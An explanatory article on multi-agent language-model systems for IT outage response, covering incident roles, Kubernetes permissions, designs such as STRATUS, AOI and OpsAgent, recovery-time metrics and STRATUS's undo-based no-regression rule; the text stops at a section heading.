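# Multi-agent AI systems for IT operations and outage response

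## What responding to an outage involves

Multi-agent AI systems for IT operations are groups of cooperating programs, each built around a large language model, that do some or all of the work of the engineer on call for an online service. They monitor the service for failures and look for the causes, and some also change the running service to restore it. Engineers did this work long before these agents existed, as part of site reliability engineering (SRE), the job of keeping a software service available and restoring it when it fails. An incident is a failure, or the threat of one, in a live service that someone must respond to. Production is the live system that users depend on.

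### From alert to review

Most incidents begin with an alert. Monitoring software detects that errors or response times have crossed a limit and pages whoever is on call. *Incident Management Guide*, a primer on Google's process by Crume, Cepoi and colleagues, advises teams to set alerts on what customers experience and mostly avoid alerts on the system's internal behaviour, since internal measures are a poor guide to user impact. Sometimes no alert fires, and a colleague or customer is the first to report the problem.

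The on-call engineer then does triage, deciding how serious the problem is and who has to be involved. In *Methodological Debugging*, Ish-Shalom and Cohen add that the team should ask whether there is time to debug or whether to go straight to an emergency failover, a question that is easy to skip under stress. A fault that affects one user can wait until morning. One Google team's rule is to declare an incident if a second team has to help, customers can see the outage, or an hour of concentrated analysis has not solved it.

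Once the team has declared an incident, people take roles. Google's *Managing Incidents* describes four. The incident commander keeps track of the overall situation, assigns work and holds every role that nobody else has taken. An operations lead works on the system, which only the operations team should modify during the incident. A communications lead keeps managers and customers informed. A planning lead files bugs, arranges handoffs between shifts and tracks how the system has changed from its normal configuration so that it can be restored afterwards.

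An invented outage in the same chapter shows the reason for that last rule. Mary is on call when her service's data centres begin to fail, one after another. She returns the servers to the previous release, which does not help, and she is too busy to tell anyone what she is trying. Without her knowledge, a colleague phones Malcolm, who deploys a change to the processor settings on the live system. The servers restart with his change and crash. Everyone was doing their job as they saw it. Two software agents with permission to change the same service can interfere with each other in the same way.

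After service returns, the responders write a postmortem describing what failed, how they found it, what they did and what would prevent a repeat. Crume and colleagues insist that it be blameless because, they argue, blaming individuals teaches the organisation nothing. The team adds the recommended repairs to its ordinary list of work.

### Diagnosis and mitigation

Engineers monitor a running service through its telemetry, the data it emits about itself. Metrics are numbers recorded over time, such as errors per second. Logs record individual operations. Traces follow one request through all the services that handle it, which matters when a single click involves dozens of them. Alerts, which software generates from the metrics, also count as telemetry.

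Diagnosis means finding which component failed and why. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* describes it as a cycle of hypothesis and test. If an application cannot reach its database, for example, either the network between them has failed or the database is refusing connections. A successful ping can rule out a network failure, and logging in to the database with the application's own credentials can rule out a refusal. The ping test can mislead, though, because a firewall may block a ping from the engineer's workstation while letting the application's traffic through. In a large system, the engineer may split the chain of components in half, check which half misbehaves, and repeat.

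Recent changes are a good place to look for the cause of an outage, since a working system tends to keep working until someone alters it or its load shifts. But not every problem closely follows a change. Google describes an internal customer whose application slowed by nearly a factor of ten on a Saturday, days after the last code or configuration push.

Mitigation is a change that restores service, whether or not anyone knows the cause. It should come first, though new engineers often find this unnatural. Google's advice on the urge to look for the root cause during a major outage is "Ignore that instinct!" Responders can divert traffic from a broken cluster to healthy ones, switch off a subsystem to reduce the load, restart a stuck program or revert the last change. A restart clears a bad internal state whatever produced it, and rerouting works as long as the other cluster is healthy and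 has room.

If responders restore service without fixing the underlying fault, it may come back. A restart can also erase evidence of what went wrong, so responders try to save logs as they go. When a bug is corrupting data beyond recovery, freezing the system may be better than restoring service quickly. Evaluations of automated responders need to score diagnosis and mitigation separately, because an agent can name the right cause without repairing anything, or end an outage with restarts without identifying the cause.

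### Kubernetes in brief

Many of the systems that agents operate run on Kubernetes, widely used software that runs containers on a cluster of machines. A container is a program packaged with everything it needs to run. Each worker machine is called a node. The smallest thing an operator can deploy is a pod, a group of one or more containers. Operators usually write a deployment instead of creating pods one at a time. A deployment specifies what should run, such as three copies of version 1.14.2 of a web server.

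Kubernetes then works to make the cluster match the declaration. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares this to a thermostat, which switches the heating on or off to bring a room to the set temperature. A controller is a program that does the same for one kind of object, in a continuous loop. If a pod dies and leaves two copies where the deployment specifies three, a controller has a third one started. Engineers call this process reconciliation, and it repairs many small failures without human intervention.

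Reconciliation cannot repair a wrong declaration. In an example from Kubernetes' *Deployments*, an operator mistypes version 1.16.1 as 1.161, and the new pod gets stuck because that version does not exist. The three old pods keep serving users, because Kubernetes replaces pods gradually and by default keeps at least 75% of them running during an update. But the cluster keeps trying to reach the state the operator declared until somebody returns the deployment to an earlier revision. Human responders and agents mostly deal with the failures that reconciliation does not fix.

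Operators usually issue such commands through kubectl, the standard command-line tool. `kubectl get pods` lists the pods and their status, and `kubectl logs` prints a container's logs. `kubectl set image` changes the version that a deployment runs, `kubectl rollout undo` returns it to an earlier revision, and `kubectl delete` removes resources. According to Kubernetes' *The kubectl command-line tool*, kubectl turns each command into requests to a central API server, which validates them and applies them to the cluster. This works the same way from an engineer's laptop and from a program inside the cluster, so an agent with an engineer's credentials can do whatever the engineer can.

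### Read actions and write actions

A read action only inspects the system, while a write action changes it. Kubernetes permissions make nearly the same distinction. The request types in Kubernetes' *Authorization* include get, list and watch, which return information, and create, update, patch and delete, which alter the cluster. The API server refuses any request that no policy allows, so an administrator can let a person or a program view information without letting them alter the cluster.

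A mistaken read wastes some time, whereas a mistaken write can lengthen the outage or start a new one. Deleting a Kubernetes deployment, for example, also deletes its running pods by default, and the service goes down. A rollback may not undo all of an agent's changes, because in Kubernetes it restores only the template from which the deployment makes its pods. Suppose an agent moves a deployment to a new version and also cuts it from ten copies to two. Rolling back restores the old version but leaves two copies to carry the load of ten. It also doesn't recover the requests that failed in the meantime.

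Reads are not entirely safe either. A program with permission to list a cluster's secrets receives the passwords and keys inside them. Some diagnostic steps are also hard to classify as reads or changes. Engineers debug by using kubectl to run commands inside a live container, but it can run any command, including ones that change the container. Google points out that turning on detailed logging may make a slow service slower and so confuse the diagnosis.

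### Agents, alone and in groups

An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model receives a description of the problem and chooses a tool, such as a log search or a kubectl command. Ordinary software runs the command and returns the output, and the model chooses again until it reaches a stopping point. Tool access is the set of actions this software will carry out for the model. Without tools, the model can only write about an outage, but kubectl access with write permission lets it change the cluster, which can end an outage or cause one.

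Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of the field, reserve the word "agentic" for systems that keep track of their state across steps, select their own tools or actions and carry out plans of several steps, with or without human approval along the way. They describe each level of autonomy $k$ by three sets:

$$A_k = (T_k^{\text{read}},\ T_k^{\text{write}},\ G_k)$$

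The first two sets hold the read tools and the write tools that the agent may use. The second set is empty for a read-only assistant. $G_k$ holds the gates that the agent cannot bypass, such as policy checks, human approvals and rules for undoing a change. The notation correctly shows that autonomy depends on permissions and checks as well as on the model, so the same model can be at the bottom of the autonomy ladder in one company and near the top in another.

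In a multi-agent system, several agents with separate roles, instructions or permissions work on one task. An orchestrator, which may be a fixed program or another agent, decides which agent works next and passes results between them. This arrangement resembles the division of work between an incident commander and an operations lead. A designer can also copy the rule that only one party changes the system during an incident, by giving write access to a single agent.

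Bilal and colleagues drew on 185 records and judge the evidence comparatively strong for read-only assistants and for diagnosis with tools, but much less complete for systems that change configurations or run without a person in the loop.

### Time to resolution

Operators and vendors often report speed as MTTR, the mean time from the start or detection of an incident to its end. This definition doesn't specify exactly when timing starts or stops. Martin Check, an SRE manager on the Microsoft Azure team, gives a careful definition in O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*. Azure adds up the time it takes to detect the problem, engage the right engineer and mitigate it. Timing starts when customers first feel the impact, even if no monitor has detected it.

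In a hypothetical outage, customers lose service at 14:00, an alert fires at 14:20, and an engineer starts work at 14:30 and restores service at 14:50. The team fixes the underlying bug at 18:00.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Customers affected | Service restored | 50 minutes |
| Alert fires | Service restored | 30 minutes |
| Engineer starts work | Service restored | 20 minutes |
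| Customers affected | Bug removed | 240 minutes |

Suppose an agent starts work when the alert fires and restores service by 14:30. Azure measures from the start of the outage, so its figure falls from 50 minutes to 30, a cut of 40%. Measured from the alert, the time falls from 30 minutes to 10, a cut of 67%. If the measurement ends only when the bug is fixed, and that still happens at 18:00, the agent saves no time. Measuring from detection also leaves out the time taken to detect the outage, which can be substantial. Azure's time to detect was ten times higher when customers found the outage before the monitoring did.

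Reported recovery times also depend on how they are averaged. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* defines recovery time much as Azure does, from the start of customer impact to mitigation, but uses the time of declaration if the start of impact wasn't recorded. The company's "MTTR" is the median of these times over a rolling 30 days, although the M usually stands for "mean". For five incidents lasting 10, 15, 20, 25 and 300 minutes, the median is 20 minutes and the mean is 74.

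Some reliability engineers would stop using MTTR altogether. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a report for Google, Davidovič used simulation and statistical analysis to argue that MTTR and similar metrics are poorly suited to making decisions or tracking incident trends. In *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, a talk by two Datadog engineers, de Vesine and Luck complain that such metrics lead to "spurious insights and perverse incentives", especially because incidents are infrequent. When a quarter has few incidents, one long outage can raise the average enough to hide a real improvement. A lower MTTR in the months after a company installs an agent is therefore weak evidence that the agent lowered it.

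### A short history

For a long time, automation in this work meant writing runbooks, which are step-by-step instructions for known kinds of failure, and turning the most frequent steps into programs. Statistical methods added two kinds of software, known as AIOps (AI for IT operations). One kind learns the normal range of a metric or the usual pattern of log lines and flags departures from it. The other follows the dependencies between services to narrow down where a fault began. Bilal and colleagues warn against replacing these tools with language models, because methods that use dependency graphs need less computation and give results that people can interpret. Kephart and Chess had already described a more ambitious goal, autonomic computing, in which computer systems would configure and repair themselves.

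Until about 2024, language models in outage response mostly grouped events, summarised incidents for engineers and helped them write queries. In 2025 researchers presented agents that act on the system, including STRATUS, a multi-agent system that diagnoses and mitigates failures. Commercial products soon followed. Amazon previewed its AWS DevOps Agent at the re:Invent conference in 2025, and InfoQ's *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation* reports that it has since gone on general sale. By December 2026 the company NeuBird was selling an agent that serves as incident commander and calls people in when it needs their judgment. This description comes from *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026), which relies on an interview with NeuBird's president and cites no independent test.

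## How cooperating agents divide an incident

A designer who divides an incident among several agents must decide what each agent may read, which agents may change the live system, and what determines which agent acts next. Research papers and vendors' product pages describe several ways to do this. They are good evidence of how a system is meant to work but much weaker evidence of how well it works.

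### A wrong port, from detection to repair

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the fullest accounts of such a design. One of its example failures occurs in a small social network running on Kubernetes. Programs in a cluster usually reach each other through a Kubernetes service, a fixed address that forwards traffic to a group of pods. The service's configuration includes a target port, the port on which those pods listen. If somebody sets it wrongly, the pods keep running, but their traffic arrives at a port where nothing is listening. Users' posts then fail with the error "Failed to upload user mentions to user-mention-service".

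STRATUS gives the incident to four agents.

| Agent | Reads | Passes on | May change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Logs, traces, state of the cluster | A report of the failure | Nothing |
| Diagnosis | That report, telemetry, state of the cluster | The suspected component and cause | Nothing |
| Mitigation | Both agents' output, state of the cluster | A changed system, ready for checking | The cluster, within command rules |
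| Undo | The record of changes made so far | The system in its earlier state | Only what the mitigation agent changed |

The detection agent finds the failing requests in logs and traces. Chen and colleagues withhold raw metrics from the agents because language models interpret long sequences of numbers poorly.

The diagnosis agent starts from the traces. A tool finds the requests that ended in an error and lists the last service each one reached, with a warning that the real fault may be elsewhere. With the port fault, the agent has to work out whether the service named in the error has crashed, has lost its database or can't be reached. Listing the pods would show them running, and describing the Kubernetes service would show the port number. The agent needs only read actions for this, and its sandbox blocks anything else.

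The mitigation agent uses the diagnosis to plan a fix and breaks the plan into steps. In this incident, a single patch that restores the correct port number may be enough. The agent writes the change in ordinary English and a tool translates it into a kubectl command, which other software checks before running it. The checker blocks interactive sessions and the deletion of namespaces (named sections of a cluster). It also blocks commands chained together with pipes or semicolons, because nobody could verify every possible combination. Where Kubernetes allows it, the command first goes through a dry run, in which the API server processes the request without saving the result. These rules prevent stalls as well as damage. Chen and colleagues report that without them, 10.5% of the commands from the GPT-4o version would have left the system hanging.

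STRATUS then checks that the original alert has cleared, that user requests succeed, and that components such as pods and storage volumes are healthy. The work ends only when all three checks pass. Pods look healthy even with a wrong port, so a check of component health alone would pass while the site was still broken. In another test, a container started the wrong program. Every pod was running at the first check, but 115 of 117 requests failed. The agent kept investigating, corrected the program, and passed the second check with no failures in 120 requests.

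If a check fails, the undo agent reverses the mitigation agent's changes from last to first, using the earlier state that STRATUS saved for each changed object. STRATUS refuses actions it cannot reverse or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. The undo agent follows the saved records mechanically, and Chen and colleagues concede that it is "arguably not intelligent". They keep it separate so they can give it a better policy later. After the undo, diagnosis restarts with written notes on the failed attempt, for up to nine retries. A formal rule governs which changes may stand and is meant to keep the agents from making the outage worse.

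A state machine, rather than a language model, chooses which agent goes next. This fixed program allows only moves from detection to diagnosis, from diagnosis to mitigation and, after a failed attempt, to undo and back to diagnosis. It also lets only one agent with write access run at a time. The models choose what to inspect and which repair to try.

AIOpsLab, a test suite in which researchers deliberately break small cloud applications, has three variants of the port fault. The GPT-4o version of STRATUS repaired all three, in two to three and a half minutes each. It scored 0%, 50% and 50% on separate tasks where it only had to identify the root cause of the same faults. An agent can apparently correct a port number without classifying the fault the way the graders require.

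### A planner that cannot run commands

In STRATUS, the mitigation agent both plans and carries out repairs. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AOI* that this couples reasoning too tightly to execution, so they split the two jobs.

AOI's planner, the Observer, tracks hypotheses and decides at each turn whether to investigate, make a change or declare the task finished. It cannot run commands itself. To check the port, it would instruct the Probe, which can run only read commands such as `kubectl get` and `kubectl logs`. To correct the port, it would instruct the Executor, which can change the cluster only with commands on a permitted list. The Executor may have the Probe check once more before making a change.

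Both agents send their raw output to a fourth agent, the Compressor, which removes repeated lines and condenses the rest to fit a fixed length limit. The Observer sees only the condensed output of the latest turn and short summaries of all earlier turns.

Yang and colleagues contrast this with systems that rely on prompt instructions to keep agents safe, which is a little unfair to STRATUS because it also enforces its read-only roles in software. AOI does go further in separating the agent that forms the plan from the agent that holds write access. According to the paper, changes happen only after the system has gathered and verified enough evidence, but the Observer, a language model, decides when to call the Executor. The list of permitted commands restricts the kinds of command the Executor can run but does little to ensure that a command is the right one. For example, a list that allows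 patches to a service also allows a patch that sets another wrong port.

### Specialists and rival hypotheses

Some vendors divide the work by technology instead of by permission. Komodor's *Why the Agentic AI Approach Is Critical for Real-World Reliability* describes Klaudia, the company's system for Kubernetes operations. An orchestrator acts as incident commander over specialist agents for Kubernetes, databases, cloud infrastructure and networks. The specialists investigate competing theories in parallel. The orchestrator ranks them by evidence and confidence and presents them to engineers, who can redirect the investigation.

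With the port fault, a Kubernetes agent might examine the pods and their recent events while a network agent tests the connection and a database agent looks for lost sessions. Two of those checks would find nothing, but the system would not have to guess correctly where to look first. Komodor says that Klaudia uses hundreds of specialised agents, but does not explain how the system produces the confidence scores that the ranking depends on.

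In an AWS example, a shop's checkout service slows down at peak time, and AWS's DevOps Agent considers three explanations at once: a configuration change made 20 minutes earlier, a slow payment gateway, and a nearly full pool of database connections. The agent finds that the configuration change affected only the amount of detail in the logs, and that the gateway slowed down only after the checkout did. The connection pool is at 94% of capacity, and its trouble began when the slowdown did. The agent finds no evidence against this explanation, so it names the pool as the root cause.

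Looking for evidence against a theory is better than stopping at the first evidence for it, and it rules out the first two explanations. The third conclusion is less certain. Connections also pile up when something else slows requests, so a full connection pool can be another symptom rather than the cause.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026), a paper from IBM Research, presents a method for dealing with this kind of mistake. In its example, a flash sale sends extra traffic from a website's front end through two other services to a database, which runs out of memory. An agent starts from an alert partway along the chain, follows the errors to the database and finds an out-of-memory error, which looks like a textbook root cause. Operators restart the database, but this doesn't stop the extra traffic that filled its memory.

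One method gives an ordinary program, the controller, a map of the dependencies between components and a queue of components to examine. For each component, the controller gives a language model a small set of evidence: the component's telemetry, its neighbours and any conclusions already reached about those neighbours. The model labels the component healthy, an origin of the failure, a symptom or undecided. Whenever a label changes, the controller passes the new label to the component's neighbours and puts them back in the queue. A database first labelled an origin can therefore be relabelled a symptom once the model has seen what happened upstream. If a label keeps changing back and forth, the controller marks the component undecided. The search stops when the queue is empty or the controller reaches its step limit. The controller then reports the origins that have no other origin upstream.

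IBM appears to use the same method in Instana, its monitoring product, under the slightly different name "Exploration Over Graph". The design is closer to a guided search than to Klaudia's panel of specialists, although IBM advertises Instana's investigations as the work of collaborating agents. A controller queues components and asks the model about them one at a time. Instana also gathers the deployments and configuration changes made between 60 minutes before an incident began and 20 minutes after, which would be a quick way to find a recently altered port. According to IBM's *Intelligent incident investigation*, Instana records the hypotheses tested, the evidence and the components inspected so that engineers can review the reasoning afterwards.

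### Agents from different companies

A company that rents servers from several cloud providers may have an agent from each of them. Dynatrace's *Orchestrate multicloud AI agents for autonomous incident resolution* describes Cloud SRE Agents, an app that distributes problems among the agents of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Customers write the rules for assigning problems, which can depend on the cloud account involved, the kind of problem, the type of component or how much of an agent's monthly time budget remains.

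When Dynatrace's monitoring detects a problem, the app sends it to every agent whose rule matches, and they investigate in parallel. Each provider's agent can reach records that Dynatrace cannot, such as the permission settings of a customer's cloud account. The app tracks their progress, flags stalled investigations and writes the findings into the page the on-call engineer is already using.

Dynatrace also sends the other company's agent the suspected root cause. An agent that starts from a named service on a named host has much less to search than one that receives only an alert that something in the account is wrong. But if Dynatrace has named the wrong service, the second agent starts its search in the wrong place.

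Dynatrace and AWS describe the division of labour differently. Dynatrace presents the AWS DevOps Agent as investigating and remediating problems. AWS states that its agent writes a mitigation plan, including steps for reversing it, and leaves a person to carry it out. The agent can create only tickets and support cases. A team that connects the two products would need to establish which description fits its setup before relying on either.

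### Peer review and the case against debate

*From Observability Data to Diagnosis* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes OpsAgent, a system whose agents criticise each other. OpsAgent only diagnoses failures, and engineers make the repairs. Ordinary software first reduces the telemetry to a short text that lists unusual metric readings, rare log lines containing words such as "fatal" or "crash", and slow calls between services. Three agents read this text. One works out when the failure began, another what type of failure it is, and the third which component caused it.

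Luo and colleagues give all three agents the same evidence because they think it is a mistake to divide agents by type of data. An agent that sees only logs and another that sees only metrics may form incompatible pictures of the same incident. After the agents answer, an orchestrator sends each answer and its reasoning to the other two, which point out weak evidence and alternative explanations. Each agent then revises its own answer.

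Chen and colleagues rejected this kind of exchange for STRATUS. They write that, in their experience, conversations and debates do not suit SRE work, which has to be quick and has to allow engineers to reason about safety. They offer no experiment to support this. The point about time is plausible, since every round of review adds model calls while users wait. OpsAgent takes 2.5 to 3.3 minutes for a diagnosis, though that covers all of its work, not only the reviews. On safety, a fixed order lets engineers work out in advance every situation in which an agent with write access can run, which they could not do if the agents chose the next step by discussion. This concern does not apply to OpsAgent, because none of its agents can change anything, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to.

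Peer review did not make OpsAgent's reasoning reliable. Three senior graduate researchers with on-call experience gave its reports an average of 4.5 out of 5 for consistency but only 3.1 for rationality, which covered whether the evidence supported the causal claims. That gap is worrying for engineers who have to approve repairs based on these reports, because a coherent explanation is easy to accept even when the evidence doesn't support it.

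OpsAgent is also meant to improve with use. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model behind each of the three agents, rewarding correct answers and good reasoning. The agents also store lessons from solved cases, indexed by symptom, and look them up when similar symptoms return. In live use, the system treats a successful repair as confirming the diagnosis. If the repair fails, the agents try again with a note that their last answer was wrong. But a repair can succeed for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis, as restarts often do, and then the agents would store a false lesson.

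### Reasons for using several agents

Designers most often give specialisation as the reason for dividing an incident among agents. Chen and colleagues want each agent to have a well-defined role and matching tools, and want to be able to replace one agent without rebuilding the others.

Another reason to divide an incident among agents is the amount of text involved. A language model can take in only so much at once, and its attention degrades well before it reaches that limit. In *Beyond AI in the Wild*, a master's thesis on diagnosis in Kubernetes, Martini argues that raw traces obscure the relevant anomalies and make the model more likely to invent an explanation. In his system, fixed rules first pick out abnormal metrics and failed pods. Several agents then work on small parts of the problem in parallel, and a later step combines their findings.

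The main argument for AOI is that its agents have separate permissions. Its designers cite the principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security that a program should have only the access its job requires.

Some of these benefits don't require several agents. Filtering the telemetry would help a single agent too, and Kubernetes can restrict a single agent to read-only actions. Dividing the roles also separates the agent that reads thousands of log lines from the agent that can change the cluster, so if the first misreads something, the second has a chance to notice. It takes experiments to show whether groups of agents repair more outages than one agent does.

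### Where coordination fails

The mitigation agent may also act on a wrong diagnosis. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may repair a healthy service if the detection agent points to the wrong place, and their appendix contains a run in which a mistaken theory led to something close to that.

The fault in that run was missing storage. Someone had redeployed a hotel-booking application without the definitions its databases needed to obtain disk space, so the databases could not start. In the front end's log, the mitigation agent found a refused connection to Consul, a service that the application's components use to find one another. The front end had logged this error in the same second it started. The agent found that Consul was running and correctly configured, and that no network rule was blocking it. It still concluded that the connection to Consul was the root cause and submitted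 its work without changing anything. All 117 test requests failed.

STRATUS then discovered the storage problem, but created a storage definition of the wrong type. After more failed submissions, it undid the change and wrote notes for the next attempt. The notes listed the suspected Consul fault as a root cause. On the second attempt, the agent wrote that the previous run had already identified the root causes. It checked Consul again, still found nothing wrong, and restarted it anyway before creating the six storage definitions the application needed. The results list this task as solved, after 152 steps and $6.70 in model fees.

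Another flaw in the notes was the claim that Kubernetes had failed to recognise the new storage definition, which the undo agent had by then deleted. STRATUS had returned the cluster to its earlier state, but the notes still described the later one. Chen and colleagues list several defences against this sort of error, including one that discards misleading thoughts from earlier agents, but they assess these only in a conceptual table, without measurements.

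Jha and colleagues found that early beliefs are just as hard to shift when an agent works alone. When they reordered the same information to put paths from the symptoms to the cause first, the agents' score for diagnosing correctly in most of their runs improved by 14% to 70%, depending on the model. If the order of evidence matters this much to a single agent, a conclusion that another agent passes on without its evidence could be even harder to correct.

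Evidence gets lost because agents have to summarise it before they know what matters. A line about a port number may look trivial until someone finds that the pods behind it are healthy. Jha and colleagues report that agents rarely ignored relevant evidence once they had it. More often, they had never fetched it. This is a particular concern for AOI, because if its Compressor drops the decisive line, the Observer cannot see the original. It can only send the Probe to query again, which it will do only if it infers that something may be missing.

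Finally, two agents may change the same thing. STRATUS prevents this among its own agents by letting only one of them write at a time, but Chen and colleagues state that their safety rule assumes no other agent is making changes at the same time. An engineer or another company's agent does not have to wait for STRATUS's lock. Dynatrace's app can send one problem to several agents, and its description mentions tracking them and recording their actions but not a lock between them. Undoing a change can also erase another agent's fix. Suppose STRATUS tries an unsuccessful change to the service with the wrong port, and a cloud provider's agent later sets the port correctly. If STRATUS then restores the copy it saved at the start, the wrong port comes back.

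## A formal rule against making an outage worse

STRATUS needs write access to repair a live system, but that access also lets it cause damage. Chen and colleagues call this risk a main barrier to using autonomous agents on critical systems. Their safety rule, Transactional No-Regression, requires each repair attempt to leave the outage no more severe than before, and an undo agent reverses any attempt that fails to do so. A short proof shows that the severity the agents observe between attempts never rises above its starting level.

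The proof is valid if its assumptions hold, but several of them are hard to satisfy in a live service. The proof also covers only the moments between attempts.

### Scoring an outage

The rule needs a number for how bad an outage is. For a system in state $s$, the severity is

$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of active alerts, and $|V|$ is the number of broken service-level agreements, which are promises to customers about things like uptime. $|L|$ is the number of unhealthy nodes, a measure of lost capacity. The three weights must be positive, but the paper does not give their values. A complete system collapse has infinite severity.

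With weights of 1, 2 and 3, an outage with five alerts, two broken agreements and one unhealthy node scores 5 + 4 + 3 = 12. Every alert adds the same amount, whether it concerns a slow internal report or failing payments.

### A repair as a transaction

The word "transactional" comes from databases. When a bank moves money between two accounts, its database makes both changes or neither, so a crash halfway through cannot lose the money. STRATUS likewise treats a repair plan as one transaction, a sequence of commands that it keeps or reverses as a whole. The rule rests on three assumptions:

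- **One writer at a time.** Only one agent that can change the system runs at any moment, and it has exclusive access while it works.
- **Exact undo.** Undoing a transaction returns the system to precisely the state it was in beforehand.
- **A limit on length.** A transaction contains at most $K$ commands, and STRATUS sets $K = 20$.

Chen and colleagues chose a limit of 20 based on how many steps agents need to succeed. With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved none of the AIOpsLab problems when limited to three steps and 53.5% when limited to ten, and agents gained little from more than 15. The limit keeps a transaction short but does not restrict the harm each command can do, and a single command can shut down every copy of a service.

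Before the first command, the mitigation agent records the state of the system as a checkpoint. It then runs its commands in order and measures the severity again. The transaction commits, meaning that its changes stay, if the system has not crashed and

$$\mu(s_{\text{after}}) \le \mu(s_{\text{before}})$$

Otherwise the transaction aborts and the undo agent restores the checkpoint. A transaction can commit if severity stays the same, so an agent may fix one problem while causing another of equal severity. In the example above, replacing three alerts with one more unhealthy node leaves the score at 12.

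### Four repairs under the rule

Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with four repairs. The scores are examples, not measurements.

| Repair | Commands | Severity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain a node | Cordon, evict, scale | 12 → 18 → 9 | Commits at 9 |
| Upgrade a service | Scale to 0, patch, scale to 3 | 15 → 22 → 11 | Commits at 11 |
| Install a bad image | Scale to 0, patch, scale to 3 | 15 → 24 → 30 | Aborts, back to 15 |
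| Apply one hot-fix | Apply the fix | 15 → x | Commits if x is 15 or less |

To drain a node, the agent first cordons it, which stops Kubernetes from placing new pods there. It then evicts the pods already on the node and starts more copies elsewhere. The paper gives only total scores for this repair. The counts below are invented, but they produce those totals when weighted by 1, 2 and 3.

| Moment | Alerts | Broken agreements | Unhealthy nodes | Severity |
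|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 |
| Pods moving | 6 | 3 | 2 | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 |
| New copies running | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |

While the pods move, the remaining machines carry extra load. A second node becomes unhealthy, another alert fires and a third agreement breaks, which pushes the score above its starting value of 12. The new copies then reduce the load, and the score falls to 9. Since this is lower than the starting score, the transaction commits. If STRATUS required every command to keep the score at 12 or below, it would have to abandon this repair halfway.

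In the bad-image repair, the agent stops all copies of a service, switches the deployment to a faulty image (the packaged program from which a container starts) and starts three copies. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30. Because 30 is higher than the original 15, the undo agent restores the checkpoint and the score returns to 15. The lock keeps the other agents out in the meantime, so they only observe 15.

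### Why severity cannot creep upward

The proof is by induction, which means showing that a claim holds at the start and that no single step can make it false. Let $b$ be the severity when the detection agent first finds the failure. The claim is that every state between transactions has a severity of at most $b$.

The first state has severity $b$, so the claim holds at the start. Suppose it holds for the current state. If an agent only reads, the system and its severity do not change. If a transaction commits, the commit test guarantees that severity is no higher than before. If it aborts, exact undo returns the system to its state before the transaction. The claim therefore holds after any of these steps and, by induction, after every later one.

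The rule also preserves any improvement the agent has already made. Once the node drain has committed at 9, the next transaction must end at 9 or lower.

Computer scientists call this kind of rule a safety property, a guarantee that something bad never happens. It does not guarantee that the service recovers, since an agent that never issued a command would satisfy it. The claim about recovery is only that preventing agents from escalating an outage keeps eventual recovery possible.

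### The stack of recorded changes

Exact undo is easier on Kubernetes than on many other systems because STRATUS can restore an old declaration and let the controllers do most of the rest.

STRATUS records each change on a stack, a list whose newest entry is removed first. Each entry holds the command, the type of object it changed and the object's saved state. In the paper's example, an agent deletes a pod and then patches a deployment called `geo` twice. The undo agent reverses the second patch, then the first, then the deletion. Reversing the first patch before the second would leave the first patch in place, because the later step would restore the state saved between the two patches.

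The stack covers only the objects that the agent changed, so an undo leaves the rest of the cluster unchanged. In the hotel-booking failure described earlier, the agent created a storage definition with the wrong provisioner, the program that supplies disks. Kubernetes does not let anyone change the provisioner of an existing definition, so the next attempt could not have overwritten the mistake. STRATUS deleted the definition during its undo, so the next attempt could create a correct one under the same name.

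Chen and colleagues are exploring a version in which a language model chooses which changes to undo. This could preserve the useful parts of a failed repair, but it would break the assumption that a failed repair is undone exactly. They would need a new argument that a partly reversed system is no worse than the original.

### The test without undo

In 2025, Chen and colleagues removed undo from STRATUS to test how much it contributes. They ran three versions of the system with GPT-4o on the 13 AIOpsLab problems that require a repair.

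| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| No retry | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |

Retrying from wherever the last attempt ended solved only one more problem than not retrying. Returning to the original state before each retry solved six more than that, probably because failed repairs leave behind changes that make the next repair harder. The full version also took 11 times as long as the version that tried once, because it continued with problems that the other version had stopped working on.

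The difference is large, but each of the 13 problems accounts for 7.7 percentage points, and the paper does not report how much the results varied between repeated runs. The full version's score also fell when the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was raised. It scored 69.2% at a temperature of 0, the setting used in the comparison, and 33.3% at 0.8.

Undo made no difference on ITBench, another collection of deliberately broken systems. STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems both with and without undo, but only 2 when it could not retry. In eight of the 18 problems, restarting the affected pods was enough, because the software that injected the fault did not recognise the replacement pods. STRATUS could solve those problems without risky changes, and it could easily spot and correct many of its mistakes on the next attempt. Undo seems to help most when a failed attempt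 leaves behind changes that interfere with the next one.

GPT-4o's first plan worked on only two of the 13 AIOpsLab problems. A newer model that succeeds more often on its first attempt would have less to undo, so the benefit could be smaller today. These tests also don't cover every kind of outage. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how well tool-using agents recover from faults, warns that high scores on single injected faults do not guarantee resilience when failures cascade.

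In the experiment, STRATUS also follows a slightly different rule from the formal one. When an attempt fails to restore the service, STRATUS returns to the original state before it retries. Under the formal rule, an attempt that lowered severity from 15 to 11 would commit even if the service were still broken, and the next attempt would start from 11. The results therefore support returning to the original state before each retry, but the experiment does not test the severity comparison. The paper reports success, time, steps and cost, but not how far severity rose during the attempts.

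### What users experience during a repair

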